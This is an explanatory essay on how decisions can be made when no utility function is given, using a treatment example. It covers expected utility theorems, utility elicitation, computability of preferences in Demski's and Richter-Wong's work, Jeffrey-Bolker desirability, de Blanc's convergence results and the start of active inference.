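# Deciding Under Uncertainty Without a Given Utility Function

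## What does a decision need besides beliefs about the world?

Decision theory studies how a person, organisation or machine should choose when the consequences are uncertain. Its standard form, Bayesian decision theory, needs probabilities for the possible outcomes of each option and a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number. The better option is the one with the higher expected utility. Textbook problems include both inputs, but in real problems often only the probabilities are available. For example, a hospital can count how many of its operations succeeded, but that count doesn't measure how much a particular patient would mind a partial recovery. Philosophers, economists, physicians and computer scientists have all developed methods for making decisions when no utility function is given. It is not obvious whether several of these methods avoid using one or only move it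 to another part of the method.

### From evidence to predictions

Take a patient with an illness that has two treatments, surgery and a drug. Surgery cures patients whose tissue responds to it and does nothing for the rest. Before any test, the surgeon thinks it as likely as not that this patient is a responder. A scan then comes back positive, and scans of this kind come back positive for 70% of responders and 30% of everyone else. Bayes' rule gives the probability the surgeon should now hold in the hypothesis H (the patient is a responder) in the light of the evidence E (the positive scan):

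P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(E | H) is 0.7 and P(H) is 0.5. P(E), the overall chance of a positive scan, is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.5. P(H | E) is therefore 0.35 / 0.5, or 0.7. Statisticians call this updated probability the posterior. It can serve as the starting point for the next piece of evidence. A second positive scan would raise it to about 0.84 if the two scans err independently.

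To get from a posterior about the patient's tissue to a prediction about treatments, the surgeon needs a world model, which is a learned model of what will follow from each available action. In this problem the world model fits in a table, but in large problems it may be a neural network trained on records of past actions and their results.

| Treatment | Full recovery | Partial recovery | No recovery |
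|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Drug | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Nothing in the table makes surgery a better or a worse idea than the drug. To get from the table to a choice, expected utility theory multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability under a given action, and adds up the results:

EU(action) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome | action) × u(outcome)

If full recovery has a utility of 1, no recovery 0, and partial recovery u, then surgery has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. The drug has an expected utility of u, so it is better exactly when u exceeds 0.7.

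A violinist might put u at 0.3 because a partial recovery would end their career, while a retired man who mostly wants to be out of pain might put it at 0.9. They can agree on every number in the table and still correctly choose different treatments. More evidence about the world wouldn't generally resolve this. If a better scan changed the chance of success from 0.7 to p, the threshold for u would also become p, and the choice would still depend on whether the patient's u was above or below it. Everyone who ranks the three outcomes in the usual order would make the same choice only if surgery were certain to work or certain to fail.

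The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses "utility" to cover everything that moves the agent for or against an outcome, including moral commitments and bodily cravings, so utility is not a measure of pleasure or health. If the violinist wants to play again mainly for her orchestra's sake, her u already includes that reason.

### What the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem delivers

Early in the twentieth century, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto doubted that utilities like 0.3 or 0.9 could have any basis. They argued that choices between outcomes that are certain reveal only an order of preference, and that any numbers that respect the order are as good as any others. If they were right, expected utility would be useless for the treatment decision, because the violinist and the retired man rank the outcomes in the same order (full recovery, then partial, then none) but need opposite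 advice.

Frank Ramsey saw in 1926 that choices between risky options reveal more than an order. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern turned a simpler version of the idea into a theorem in 1944. Their objects of choice are lotteries, options that yield various outcomes with stated probabilities. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets it out, the theorem puts four conditions on an agent's preferences among lotteries:

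- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds one at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, this stays true after someone mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with a third lottery.

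An agent's preferences meet these conditions if and only if some utility function exists such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. (The theorem also assumes that only the final odds matter to the agent, so that a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries is worth the same as the simple lottery it boils down to.)

The proof constructs the utility function. Continuity guarantees that the agent finds each outcome exactly as good as some gamble between the best and worst outcomes. Independence lets us replace each prize in a lottery with its matching gamble without changing how good the lottery is. Every lottery then reduces to a single chance of the best outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise, and the agent prefers the lottery with the larger chance. That chance is the lottery's expected utility. In the treatment example, u is the probability of success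 at which the patient would find surgery and the drug equally good. A patient who preferred full recovery to partial, but would not accept any risk of no recovery to get it, would violate continuity, and no such u would exist for them.

The theorem determines the utility function except for its zero and unit, which are arbitrary. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares this with temperature. Temperatures of 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so "twice as hot" means nothing, but the larger of two temperature gaps is the same on both scales. Similarly, if we multiply every utility in the treatment example by 4 and add 1, full recovery is worth 5, no recovery 1, and partial recovery 4u + 1. Surgery then has an expected utility of 3.8, and the drug is still better exactly when u exceeds 0.7.

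Utilities therefore can't be compared between people. Two patients may both have a u of 0.8, while the scale from 0 to 1 runs from misery to joy for one and from bad to slightly less bad for the other. Their preferences among lotteries would be identical despite this difference.

A second limit, which matters more for what follows, is that the theorem starts from the agent's preferences and summarises them, so it can't help a patient who hasn't formed any. It also doesn't provide beliefs, since the probabilities in its lotteries are given. In 1954 Leonard Savage removed the assumption of given probabilities. His options assign an outcome to each possible state of the world. From a sufficiently rich and orderly set of preferences among these options, he derived a unique probability function and a utility function that is again unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

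Actual preferences are often not that orderly. The best-known example is from Maurice Allais. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, one of 100 tickets will win. Many people prefer a certain 2,400 dollars to a lottery in which 33 tickets pay 2,500 dollars, 66 pay 2,400 and one pays nothing. Many of the same people prefer a lottery in which 33 tickets pay 2,500 dollars to one in which 34 pay 2,400, where the remaining tickets pay nothing. If the utility of getting nothing is set at 0, the first preference implies that 0.34 × u(2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u(2,500), and the second implies that it is smaller. No utility function can satisfy both. Some decision theorists call these people irrational, and others reject independence. Either way, such a person has no utility function of this kind to measure.

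### Measuring utility with the standard gamble

The standard gamble turns the construction in the proof into an interview question. It measures the utility of an outcome by the smallest chance of the best outcome (otherwise the worst) that a person would accept in its place. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) gives a typical medical wording. The patient imagines living with some limiting condition and says whether she would take a new drug that cures it with probability p and otherwise causes a painless death. The interviewer varies p until her answer changes. If it changes at 0.8, the condition has utility 0.8 on a scale from death at 0 to health at 1.

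The ends of the scale don't have to be death and perfect health. The interviewers in *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place* could offer a choice between a guaranteed good reconstruction of the breast and a gamble with a 95% chance of an excellent one and a 5% chance of a poor one, then lower the chance of the excellent one. In the treatment example, the ends are full recovery and no recovery, so the surgery is itself a standard gamble with p at 0.7. Asking the patient whether her u exceeds 0.7 is therefore the same as asking her to pick a treatment. Putting numbers on her preferences helps only when the problem is too large to answer directly. The model of prenatal testing that Chajewska and colleagues used has 108 possible outcomes, which differ in the test, the condition of the fetus, the loss of the pregnancy, what the mother learns and whether she can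 have another child. Nobody can rank all the strategies that lead to these outcomes by looking at them, but a computer can calculate the ranking from the utilities and probabilities.

Robinson, Breckons and colleagues (2025), in *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures*, put such questions to 302 British adults, a sample representative of the population by age, sex and region. They read descriptions of three types of seizure that people with a brain tumour may have. Risking death to avoid one bad day is hardly a realistic choice, so the researchers used a chained standard gamble. Respondents first valued a poor "anchor" state against death and perfect health, and then valued the seizure against the anchor and perfect health. If someone valued the anchor at 0.3 and considered the seizure equivalent to a gamble with a 0.4 chance of perfect health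 and a 0.6 chance of the anchor, the seizure's utility would be 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58.

The mean utilities ranged from 0.52 for the most severe type of seizure to 0.61 for the mildest, with standard deviations of 0.37 to 0.38. The largest possible standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 1 is 0.5. If partial recovery in the treatment example had a mean utility of 0.61 and the same spread, choosing for the average patient would mean surgery, but some patients would have a u above 0.7 and be better off with the drug. Some of the spread is probably noise from people answering a strange question for the first time, which can't be separated from real differences in what people value using the survey alone.

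The standard gamble also appears to be biased in one direction. Wakker and Stiggelbout argue in *Explaining Distortions in Utility Elicitation through the Rank-dependent Model for Risky Choices* that this method, regarded in medicine as the gold standard, overestimates both people's aversion to risk and the utility of impaired health. It infers utilities from choices by assuming that people weigh outcomes by their probabilities, which they don't quite do. Suppose a patient treats a 0.8 chance of full recovery as if it were 0.65. She then turns down gambles she would accept if she weighed outcomes by their probabilities, and the interviewer records a u of 0.8 when 0.65 would be nearer the truth. In the treatment example, that error changes the recommendation from surgery to the drug. *Risk-risk versus standard gamble procedures for measuring health state utilities* also found that the standard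 gamble gave substantially higher utilities than the risk-risk method, which compares two gambles instead of a gamble and a certainty. The two methods would produce the same scale if people satisfied the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, though the difficulty of the risk-risk questions might explain part of the gap.

In practice, utilities are much harder to obtain than probabilities, although Savage's theorem derives both from preferences. One can also learn probabilities from data or get them from experts, and the 0.7 for surgery applies to every patient with the same scan. Utilities, however, have to come from each person anew. Chajewska and colleagues add that people find questions about their utilities hard, that a significant share give inconsistent answers even after training, and that different techniques produce very different results for the same person. Clinicians have often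 responded by using one utility function for everybody. In prenatal care, this led to a recommendation that all women over 35 take the test, advice that Chajewska and colleagues think rarely suits all women.

### Four ways to lack a utility function

"There is no utility function" can describe quite different predicaments.

The utility function may exist but be impossible to compute. The treatment example has three outcomes, but a patient may ultimately care about whole future lives, in such detail that no procedure could compute a utility for each. Asking the patient more questions would not help, so the theory has to use something else in its calculations. The Jeffrey-Bolker theory, for example, assigns a value, called desirability, directly to a proposition such as "I recover partly".

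In other cases, the chooser may not know her own utilities. Someone who has never lived with a partial recovery may have little idea how much she would mind it. She could find out by taking the drug for a while, so a method for her case has to count what she would learn about her utilities from an option as well as what she would get from it.

Often a patient knows what she wants, but the doctor or program advising her does not. The adviser then needs a good way to ask about her preferences or infer them from what she has done before, and a rule for picking a sensible treatment while some of those preferences are still unknown.

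Finally, the designer of an automatic system may state its goal in another form, such as a set of examples, an instruction in English, or a probability distribution over the states the system should bring about (the "preference distribution" of active inference, a theory of behaviour that began in neuroscience). The goal is then already written down, and the remaining task is to work out how it ranks the available actions and whether the designer would accept that ranking.

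The situations can overlap, and people can easily mistake one for another. A doctor who runs a standard gamble assumes that the patient has a utility function u and that only the doctor doesn't know it. But a patient with no settled view will still name a probability if the doctor presses her, and her answer of 0.75 will look the same as that of someone who has lived with the condition for years.

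## Can an agent have preferences without a computable utility function?

A utility function is computable if a program can work out the utility of any outcome to any accuracy we choose. For the three outcomes of the treatment example, a lookup table is enough. Computing utility is harder when the outcomes are whole future lives or histories of the universe, because a program that has to stop can only look at part of an endless history. One response is that preferences no program can compute are useless. As the economists Richter and Wong write in *Computability, Definability, and Bounded Rationality*, "I can't use a preference that I can't compute." Abram Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, argues in effect that an agent can compute all the preferences it needs without having a computable utility function.

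### Reductive utility

Demski argues against a view he calls reductive utility, which combines three claims. On this view, a rational agent's beliefs are about the possible physical configurations of the universe, described in terms of particles, strings or whatever else turns out to be fundamental in physics. Its preferences are a utility function that gives each of these configurations, or "worlds", a number, and this function is computable. Demski had heard people defend all three claims together only in conversation and admits he might be attacking a straw man, but he thinks many people assume a good part of the view.

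On this view, an agent who cares about beauty or consciousness needs a utility function that can detect them from a description of the world in terms of particles, which mentions neither. The agent also can't have any moral uncertainty left once it knows the physical facts, unless the moral facts follow from the physical ones. But the view is less restrictive than standard reinforcement learning in one respect, because the agent can care about things that nobody ever observes, while a reinforcement learner's rewards depend on what it observes.

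The usual reason for requiring a utility function to be computable is that the agent has to use it. If the brain contains a utility function, the brain must be able to compute it.

### Why a computable utility function must be continuous

Suppose we write a world as an endless string of 0s and 1s, where each digit answers one yes-or-no question about the basic facts. A utility function U is computable if some program, given a world w and a permitted error e, always halts and prints a number within e of U(w).

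A program that halts has read only finitely many digits. Say it stopped somewhere in the first N. If we now give it a different world w′ with the same first N digits, it will go through the same steps and print the same number. Both utilities are within e of that number, so they are within 2e of each other:

|U(w) − U(w′)| ≤ 2e

We can make e as small as we like, so two worlds that agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility, which means U is continuous.

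Demski's example of a preference that breaks this rule is about pressing a button. Pressing it on any day, however late, has a utility of 10, and never pressing it has a utility of −10. A history is written as a sequence such as 0001000..., with a 1 on the day of the press. The obvious program looks for the 1 and prints 10 when it finds it, but it runs forever on the history with no press. No other program can compute this utility either. If we ask for the utility of the all-zero history with an error of at most 1, the program must halt after reading some number N of zeros and print a number between −11 and −9. It will print the same number for the history with N zeros followed by a 1, which has a utility of 10.

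If we added a digit to the front of the world's description that is 1 if anyone ever presses the button, a program could compute the utility by reading that digit alone, but an agent who learns about the button one day at a time couldn't read it. The new format also allows the string 1000..., which describes no possible history because the first digit indicates a press and the rest record none.

Someone who accepts reductive utility could be glad to lose such preferences. The button example comes from the procrastination paradox, a puzzle about agents who always find it safe to wait one more day. Computability also rules out the St. Petersburg gamble, whose prize doubles with every coin toss until the first heads and has an infinite expected value, because a continuous function on infinite strings of 0s and 1s must be bounded. Still, the button preference doesn't look crazy. People may want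 a promise without a deadline to be kept eventually, or humanity never to die out, even though they could never establish that the promise won't be kept or that humanity will last forever.

### The Jeffrey-Bolker theory

Demski's alternative starts from a much older theory. Richard Jeffrey supplied the idea and its interpretation, and Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, introduces the theory through a problem with Savage's, which treats outcomes and uncertain prospects as different things. One of Savage's examples of an outcome is a refreshing swim with friends. But a swimmer might get cramp and drown. How good the swim is depends on how likely these things are, so the swim is itself an uncertain prospect. The same is true of "partial recovery" in the treatment example, which could be followed by a relapse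 or by thirty good years.

The Jeffrey-Bolker theory therefore uses propositions for everything. The agent believes "I recover partly" to some degree and finds it desirable to some degree. Given propositions A and B, the theory needs "A or B", "A and B" and "not A", but it doesn't need complete worlds. Bolker's axioms even exclude complete worlds, because they require that every proposition other than a contradiction can be divided into more specific ones, as the swim divides into a swim with cramp and a swim without. Broome still finds it helpful to picture a proposition as a set of worlds, but it matters to Demski that the theory doesn't require this.

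The agent's preferences among propositions must meet four conditions:

- Ordering: preferences among propositions other than contradictions are complete and transitive.
- Continuity: if a series of propositions closes in on A, their places in the ranking close in on A's place.
- Averaging: if A and B can't both be true, then "A or B" ranks between them, or level with both if they are equally good.
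- Impartiality: a particular test for equal probability always gives the same result.

The test compares the probabilities of two equally good propositions, A and B, using a third proposition C that is better or worse than they are. No two of the three can be true together. If A and B are equally probable, then "A or C" and "B or C" are equally good. If A is more probable than B, then "A or C" is closer in value to A than "B or C" is to B. Impartiality requires the result to be the same for every such C.

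An agent who meets these conditions behaves as if it had a probability P and a desirability V for each proposition, such that for incompatible A and B:

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

This is an average weighted by probability. Suppose the patient thinks the probability that she will have the surgery is 0.5. The probability that she has it and recovers is then 0.35, and the probability that she has it and doesn't recover is 0.15. If recovering has a desirability of 1 and not recovering has a desirability of 0, the desirability of having surgery is 0.35 / 0.5, or 0.7, as before.

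Averaging is much less demanding than von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition, because propositions keep their own probabilities when we join them with "or". Their theory requires an agent to have preferences about gambles with any odds on any prizes, even gambles nobody could set up. Broome's example is a gamble in which tomorrow's weather depends on a coin toss. The standard gamble is a bit like this, since it asks patients about imaginary drugs. Jeffrey thought the main advantage of his theory was that agents can keep their actual beliefs about what causes what.

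This causes a problem when the propositions are about the agent's own actions. V(A) is the value of the news that A is true, and the news that I will do something may be good or bad for reasons unrelated to the action's effects. If people with a certain disease tend to avoid exercise, my decision to exercise is good news about my health even if exercise doesn't improve it. Causal decision theorists have raised strong objections of this kind. Broome grants that these objections may succeed against the theory as an account of decisions, but thinks they don't affect it as an account of how good things are.

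### The button case worked out

An agent with the button preference needs a probability that it will ever press. Suppose it puts 0.2 on never pressing, and 0.8 × 2⁻ⁿ on pressing for the first time on day n, which is 0.4 for day 1, 0.2 for day 2 and so on. The chances of pressing add up to 0.8, so at the start:

V = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6

The original probability of a press after day three was 0.1, and the probability of no press ever was 0.2. After three days without a press, these probabilities become 1/3 and 2/3, which gives a desirability of about −3.3. After k days without a press, the desirability is 10 × (4 − 2ᵏ) / (4 + 2ᵏ).

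| Days without a press | Probability of ever pressing | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.33 | −3.3 |
| 10 | 0.004 | −9.9 |

A pocket calculator can compute every row of the table, although no program can compute the utility of a whole history. The table also shows that the preference is continuous in Bolker's sense. As k grows, "no press in the first k days" approaches "never", and its desirability approaches −10. The discontinuity appears only when we compare complete histories.

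On the first day, pressing is worth 10 to this agent and waiting is worth 3.3, so it should press. Demski notes that any agent with the slightest doubt about its future self would do the same.

This example is a weaker objection to utility functions than it may seem. "10 if there is a press, −10 if there isn't" is a utility function over histories, and 6 is its expected value. As Demski acknowledges, we could have done the calculation in ordinary probability theory. The example refutes the claim that a usable utility function must be computable, but not the claims that there are worlds and that utilities belong to them. When a reader later asked why computability was part of the view, Demski answered that he had wanted to make three points and had set up "a false dichotomy for illustration". Beliefs and utilities can both attach directly to events. If they do, it's less strange to suppose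 that the function over worlds that would justify these utilities can't be computed. Demski also credited Richard Jeffrey with most of the insight.

### How far preferences determine the numbers

Unlike Savage's theorem, the Jeffrey-Bolker theory usually can't derive a unique probability function from preferences. As Broome mentions, it determines utilities only up to what mathematicians call a fractional linear transformation. Given one pair P and V, we can choose four numbers a, b, c and d and define a new pair:

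V′ = (aV + b) / (cV + d)

P′ = P × (cV + d)

The new pair satisfies the averaging formula and ranks all propositions in the same order, provided that ad − bc is positive, that cV + d is positive for every proposition, and that cV + d equals 1 for a proposition certain to be true. If c is 0, only the zero and unit of V change, and the probabilities stay the same. Otherwise the probabilities change too.

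In the button case we can take a = 0.88, b = 2, c = 0.02 and d = 0.88. Pressing is still worth 10 and never pressing −10, but the probability of ever pressing rises from 0.8 to 0.864 and the desirability at the start rises from 6 to 7.28. An agent with these numbers has exactly the same preferences as the original one. By varying c, we can give "I will press eventually" any probability between 0 and 1. However, the preferences determine the relative probabilities of equally good propositions, which is what the impartiality test measures, so a press on day 1 is twice as probable as a press on day 2 in every version.

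This freedom disappears if there is no limit to how good or how bad propositions can be, because cV + d would be negative somewhere for any c other than 0. It also disappears if we know the probabilities from another source. For example, if a record of many similar agents shows that 80% of them press eventually, c has to be 0, and we are free to choose only the zero and unit of desirability.

### Logical induction

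The agent in the button case had a convenient formula for its own future behaviour. For agents without one, Demski uses logical induction, a theory about assigning probabilities to statements that logic already settles but the agent hasn't worked out, such as whether a given program will ever halt. Ordinary probability theory is too strict for this because it requires certainty about every theorem from the start. In logical induction, the agent may revise its expectations in any way as long as nobody can too easily exploit them with a Dutch book, a set of bets that looks acceptable to the agent but guarantees it a loss.

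This approach treats utility as a quantity the agent is uncertain about, rather than as a function. The uncertainty is like ours about the trillionth digit of pi, in that the agent can change its estimate just by thinking, without learning anything new about the world. For example, a patient might find partial recovery less desirable after thinking about it for a week.

Demski presents this as a sketch and points out a serious weakness. Suppose delay has some benefit, so that pressing on day n is worth 10 − 1/n. Then there is no best day to press, since every day is worse than the next. On day 1, pressing is worth 9, and pressing tomorrow is worth 9.5. If an agent that doesn't press tomorrow never will, and so gets −10, it should wait on day 1 as long as it thinks the chance of failing to press tomorrow is below about 2.6%. This threshold shrinks every day, but an agent whose confidence in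 its future self grows fast enough will still wait forever and end up with −10.

According to Demski, an agent based on logical induction could really do this, because logical induction doesn't guarantee true beliefs about uncomputable questions, like whether a program halts or a procrastinator stops procrastinating. The agent's belief that it will press eventually is coherent every day. Demski considers this a problem for AI alignment because the agent's builders might strongly object to what it does. He leaves open how they could give it feedback that prevents the mistake.

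### A computable process with an uncomputable value

Demski expects that an agent can compute and rely on expected utilities even if the utility of a whole history is uncomputable. A reviewer questions this central step of the argument below the post. The reviewer asks how often expected utilities will be computable and gives an example where they aren't.

Suppose someone writes a random program at the beginning of time by flipping a fair coin for each digit. On day n, the button is pressed if and only if the program halts after exactly n steps. We can easily simulate this process by flipping the coins, running the program and checking each day whether it has halted. We can also compute the probability of a press on any particular day. But the probability that the button is ever pressed is the probability that a random program halts. This number, Chaitin's constant, cannot be computed to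 arbitrary accuracy by any program. If we call it H, the desirability at the start is 10H − 10(1 − H), or 20H − 10, so no program can compute that to arbitrary accuracy either.

We can still find lower bounds by running more and more programs for longer and longer. If the programs that have halted so far have a total probability of 0.6, the desirability is at least 2. But we can't compute how much programs that halt later will add to this total. An agent could announce that H is 0.9, and if the true value is lower, running more programs would never expose the error.

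The counterexample shows that evaluating propositions instead of worlds doesn't solve the problem in general, and that the button case was easy because its probabilities were tidy. It doesn't refute Demski's claim that coherent updating "can be quite easy" in some cases where the utility function is uncomputable. Demski would presumably answer with logical induction, which lets the agent estimate H every day and improve the estimate. The reviewer remains unconvinced that this works, and Demski says that such estimates needn't converge to the truth.

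The reviewer also doubts that we need uncomputable utility functions, and would prefer to understand the computable case properly before generalising it. This doubt seems justified in the original button case. Replacing "never" with "not within 1,000 days" would give a computable utility function and lower the desirability at the start by 16 × 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which would change no decision of practical interest. We can't make this substitution with the random program, because nobody can compute a deadline by which almost all of the presses that will ever happen have happened. (If we could, we could also compute H.) So uncomputable utilities make a real difference only when the agent's beliefs about the world are intractable in this way, and then expected utilities are hard to compute too.

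### Computable preferences among goods

A theorem from economics, in Richter and Wong's *Computability of Preference, Utility, and Demand* (1996), seems at first to contradict Demski. The paper considers a consumer who can only do what a computer can do. The consumer chooses between bundles of goods whose quantities are computable numbers, meaning that a program can approximate each quantity as closely as desired. A preference is computable if a program can confirm, whenever one bundle is better than another, that it is better. The program needn't be able to confirm that two bundles are equally good, and usually no program can, since two quantities that agree to a million digits may differ in the next one.

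Richter and Wong prove that every computable preference of this kind has a computable utility function, and that every computable utility function yields a computable preference. The standard constructions of a utility function rely on knowing when two bundles are equally good, so Richter and Wong had to find one that uses only strict preference. They also note that computable preferences are always continuous.

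This is consistent with the button case, because the agent's preference between complete histories isn't computable in the theorem's sense. To confirm that a history with a press is better than one without, a program would have to confirm that the second history contains no press. The agent's preferences between propositions like "no press in the first three days" and "a press tomorrow" are computable, but the theorem doesn't cover them because it is about bundles of goods. An agent can therefore have computable preferences without a computable utility function if the preferences are about propositions and we want a utility function over complete histories, but not if they are about bundles of goods.

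An agent with a computable utility function may still be unable to compute a best choice. Richter and Wong cite known examples in which the function is computable but no computable bundle within the consumer's budget maximises it. They prove that this problem doesn't arise if the function is quasiconcave, as economists often assume. Quasiconcavity means that a mixture of two bundles is never worse than the worse of the two.

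### Expected utilities that don't converge

A utility function can also be computable and still useless because its expected value doesn't exist. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (Peter de Blanc, 2007) proves this for an agent that sends its environment a number, receives a number back, and has a utility for each number it could receive. The agent gives a positive probability to every computable rule that fits the data so far. Each probability must be at least as large as some positive computable function of the rule's place in a numbered list of programs. AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learning agent, assigns probabilities to all computable environments in this way.

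The proof depends on how fast utilities can grow along the list. As j increases, the largest number that any of the first j programs returns for a given input exceeds every computable function of j infinitely often, as the Busy Beaver numbers do. For each program that sets a new record, de Blanc constructs a hypothesis that fits all the data and predicts a next number whose utility is at least as large, in absolute value, as the record. The probabilities of these hypotheses can't shrink fast enough to compensate, so infinitely many terms in the sum for expected utility are at least 1 in absolute value, and the sum doesn't converge. A computable utility function therefore has convergent expected values in this setting if and only if it is bounded.

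More data wouldn't help, since the agent can only ever test finitely many inputs and the troublesome hypotheses agree with all the test results. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that interacts with its environment forever and assigns utilities to endless sequences of perceptions. If a program can find perceptions that guarantee arbitrarily high utility, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If a program can also find perceptions that guarantee arbitrarily low utility, the expected utility of every policy is undefined, so the agent can't use it to choose between policies.

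De Blanc suggests several ways out. The simplest is to make the utility function bounded. The agent could also consider fewer hypotheses, or care about something other than its own perceptions. (He compares a utility function over perceptions to caring about how you perceive your family and friends instead of caring about them.) More surprisingly, an uncomputable utility function can help. If the utility of a sequence is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it, then utility is unbounded and uncomputable but every policy has a finite expected utility. Whether a utility function is computable and whether its expected value exists are therefore separate matters:

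| Utility | Computable? | Does its expected value exist? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 if there is ever a press, −10 otherwise | No | Yes |
| The number the environment returns | Yes | No |
| The Kolmogorov complexity of what the agent perceives | No | Yes |

Even bounded utilities for every complete history may not be enough. Some of the hypotheses that AIXI considers predict only the beginning of a history. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, discuss how an agent with a more general utility function should interpret the missing probability. It can be read as the chance that the agent dies. They argue that it's just as natural to treat it as total ignorance about what comes next, and to calculate expected utilities with Choquet integrals, a tool for imprecise probabilities. AIXI's standard way of valuing the future is a special case of this approach,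 but the most general expected utilities under the death interpretation can't be written as Choquet integrals. In the button case, a hypothesis might predict three days without a press and nothing after that. The utilities of 10 and −10 for complete histories don't determine what these three days are worth, so the agent has to add a value for them.

### When the agent's concepts change

So far we have assumed that the agent knows which propositions or worlds there are. A utility function over physical worlds has a further problem if the agent's physics is wrong. Someone who defined their utilities over arrangements of particles would have to redefine them all on learning that the world consists of quantum fields. The reviewer of Demski's post calls this the ontological crisis problem and agrees with Demski that it is real. Desirabilities for everyday propositions seem to avoid it, because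 a patient can still want to recover after physicists revise their theory of matter.

But her concept of recovery may also change. Suppose she gives partial recovery a desirability of 0.8, then learns that it comes in two kinds, one where the damaged nerve grows back and one where the brain learns to work around it. If the two are equally probable, the averaging formula requires their desirabilities to average 0.8. They could be 0.9 and 0.7, or 1 and 0.6. Or she may decide that 0.8 was wrong. The Jeffrey-Bolker theory has no rule for this, since it assumes that her preferences already cover every distinction she will ever draw.

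The reviewer similarly objects that Demski's post isn't a full solution. A full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how it revises desirabilities after observations, then prove that agents who follow the rules do well. The reviewer doesn't think that solving the problem requires giving up utility functions. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which keeps the utility function but replaces ordinary expected values with a different kind of expectation, also offers a solution, although it has difficulties of its own.

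*Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (2026), by the economist Peter Hammond, starts from a more practical version of the problem. A decision tree is a diagram of the choices and chance events that may follow from a decision. Real trees are too large to draw in full, so people cut them off. They also grow in ways nobody foresaw, which Hammond calls enlivenment. In one example, an agency considers deepening a village well. It compares the cost of drilling with the benefits of more water, and only then notices that the deeper well might lower the water table under neighbouring villages. Economists usually model such surprises by assuming a larger set of possibilities that contains everything the agent could become aware of. Hammond doesn't think anyone could formulate such a set, and does without it.

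He proposes putting a number at each point where the tree breaks off. The number is a subjective evaluation, the agent's current expectation of how good that position will turn out to have been, and it replaces the utility of a final consequence. The agent then chooses the action with the highest expected evaluation, as in ordinary Bayesian theory. Before the next decision, it drops the branches that are no longer possible, adds whatever it has since learned or thought of, and evaluates the ends of the new tree.

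Chess programs already work roughly like this. The utility of a finished game is trivial to compute, since a game can only end in a win, a draw or a loss, but even the strongest program can't follow most lines of play to the end, so it has to evaluate unfinished positions. Hammond points out that subjective evaluations underlie the Monte Carlo tree search of recent chess software. These evaluations are effectively desirabilities of propositions such as "I reach this position". A chess program can check them against the results of millions of games, but the agency with the well has nothing comparable to check against, and if it never thinks of the neighbouring villages, its evaluation will leave them out.

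## Can a goal be written as a probability distribution instead of a reward?

Demski's agent and Hammond's planner assign numbers to different things, but both use them to measure how good something is. Active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed from a theory of the brain, has the agent work with probabilities instead. One distribution describes what the agent expects to happen. Another, the preference distribution, describes what it should bring about, and the agent looks for actions that make the two more alike. In 2012, proponents of active inference claimed that this made optimal control possible without cost functions (a cost is a utility with the sign reversed).

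The idea comes from the free-energy principle. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) explains that the principle treats living things and other self-organising systems as if they were minimising surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of an observation's probability under the system's own model. A human body is hardly ever at 42 degrees, so a good model of a human gives that temperature a low probability and a high surprisal. An agent can reduce surprisal by correcting its model or by acting to make the model's predictions come true. For example, an overheating person can move into the shade, in which case the prediction of a normal temperature works like a goal.

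### From an observation to an action

An active inference agent infers what state the world is in, predicts what each plan would lead to, scores the plans, and then acts. We can apply these steps to the treatment example, where surgery has a 0.7 chance of full recovery and otherwise does nothing, while the drug guarantees a partial recovery.

The agent has just seen a positive scan and needs the probability that the patient is a responder. Bayes' rule puts it at 0.7. In large problems no computer can apply Bayes' rule exactly, so the agent starts with an approximate distribution Q over the possible states and adjusts it to minimise a quantity called variational free energy:

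F = sum over states of Q(state) × [ln Q(state) − ln P(observation, state)]

A patient has a 0.35 probability of being a responder with a positive scan and a 0.15 probability of being a non-responder with a positive scan. If Q gives the two states 0.5 each, F is 0.78. F falls to its minimum, 0.69, when Q gives 0.7 to the responder state. This minimum is the surprisal of the scan result, −ln 0.5, and any amount above it measures how far Q is from the correct posterior.

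Next, the agent uses its world model to predict the outcomes of each plan. A plan is usually a sequence of actions, but here it is a single treatment. The agent scores each plan by its expected free energy, G, where lower is better, and gives the plan a probability proportional to exp(−G). It then adds up the probabilities of all plans that begin with the same action and takes the action with the largest total. After acting, it makes a new observation and starts again. If the world model is uncertain, the agent also updates it from experience.

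### Risk, ambiguity and novelty

Researchers write expected free energy in several ways, and *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) relates four of them to one another. The version that Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, use has three kinds of terms:

G(plan) = risk + ambiguity − novelty

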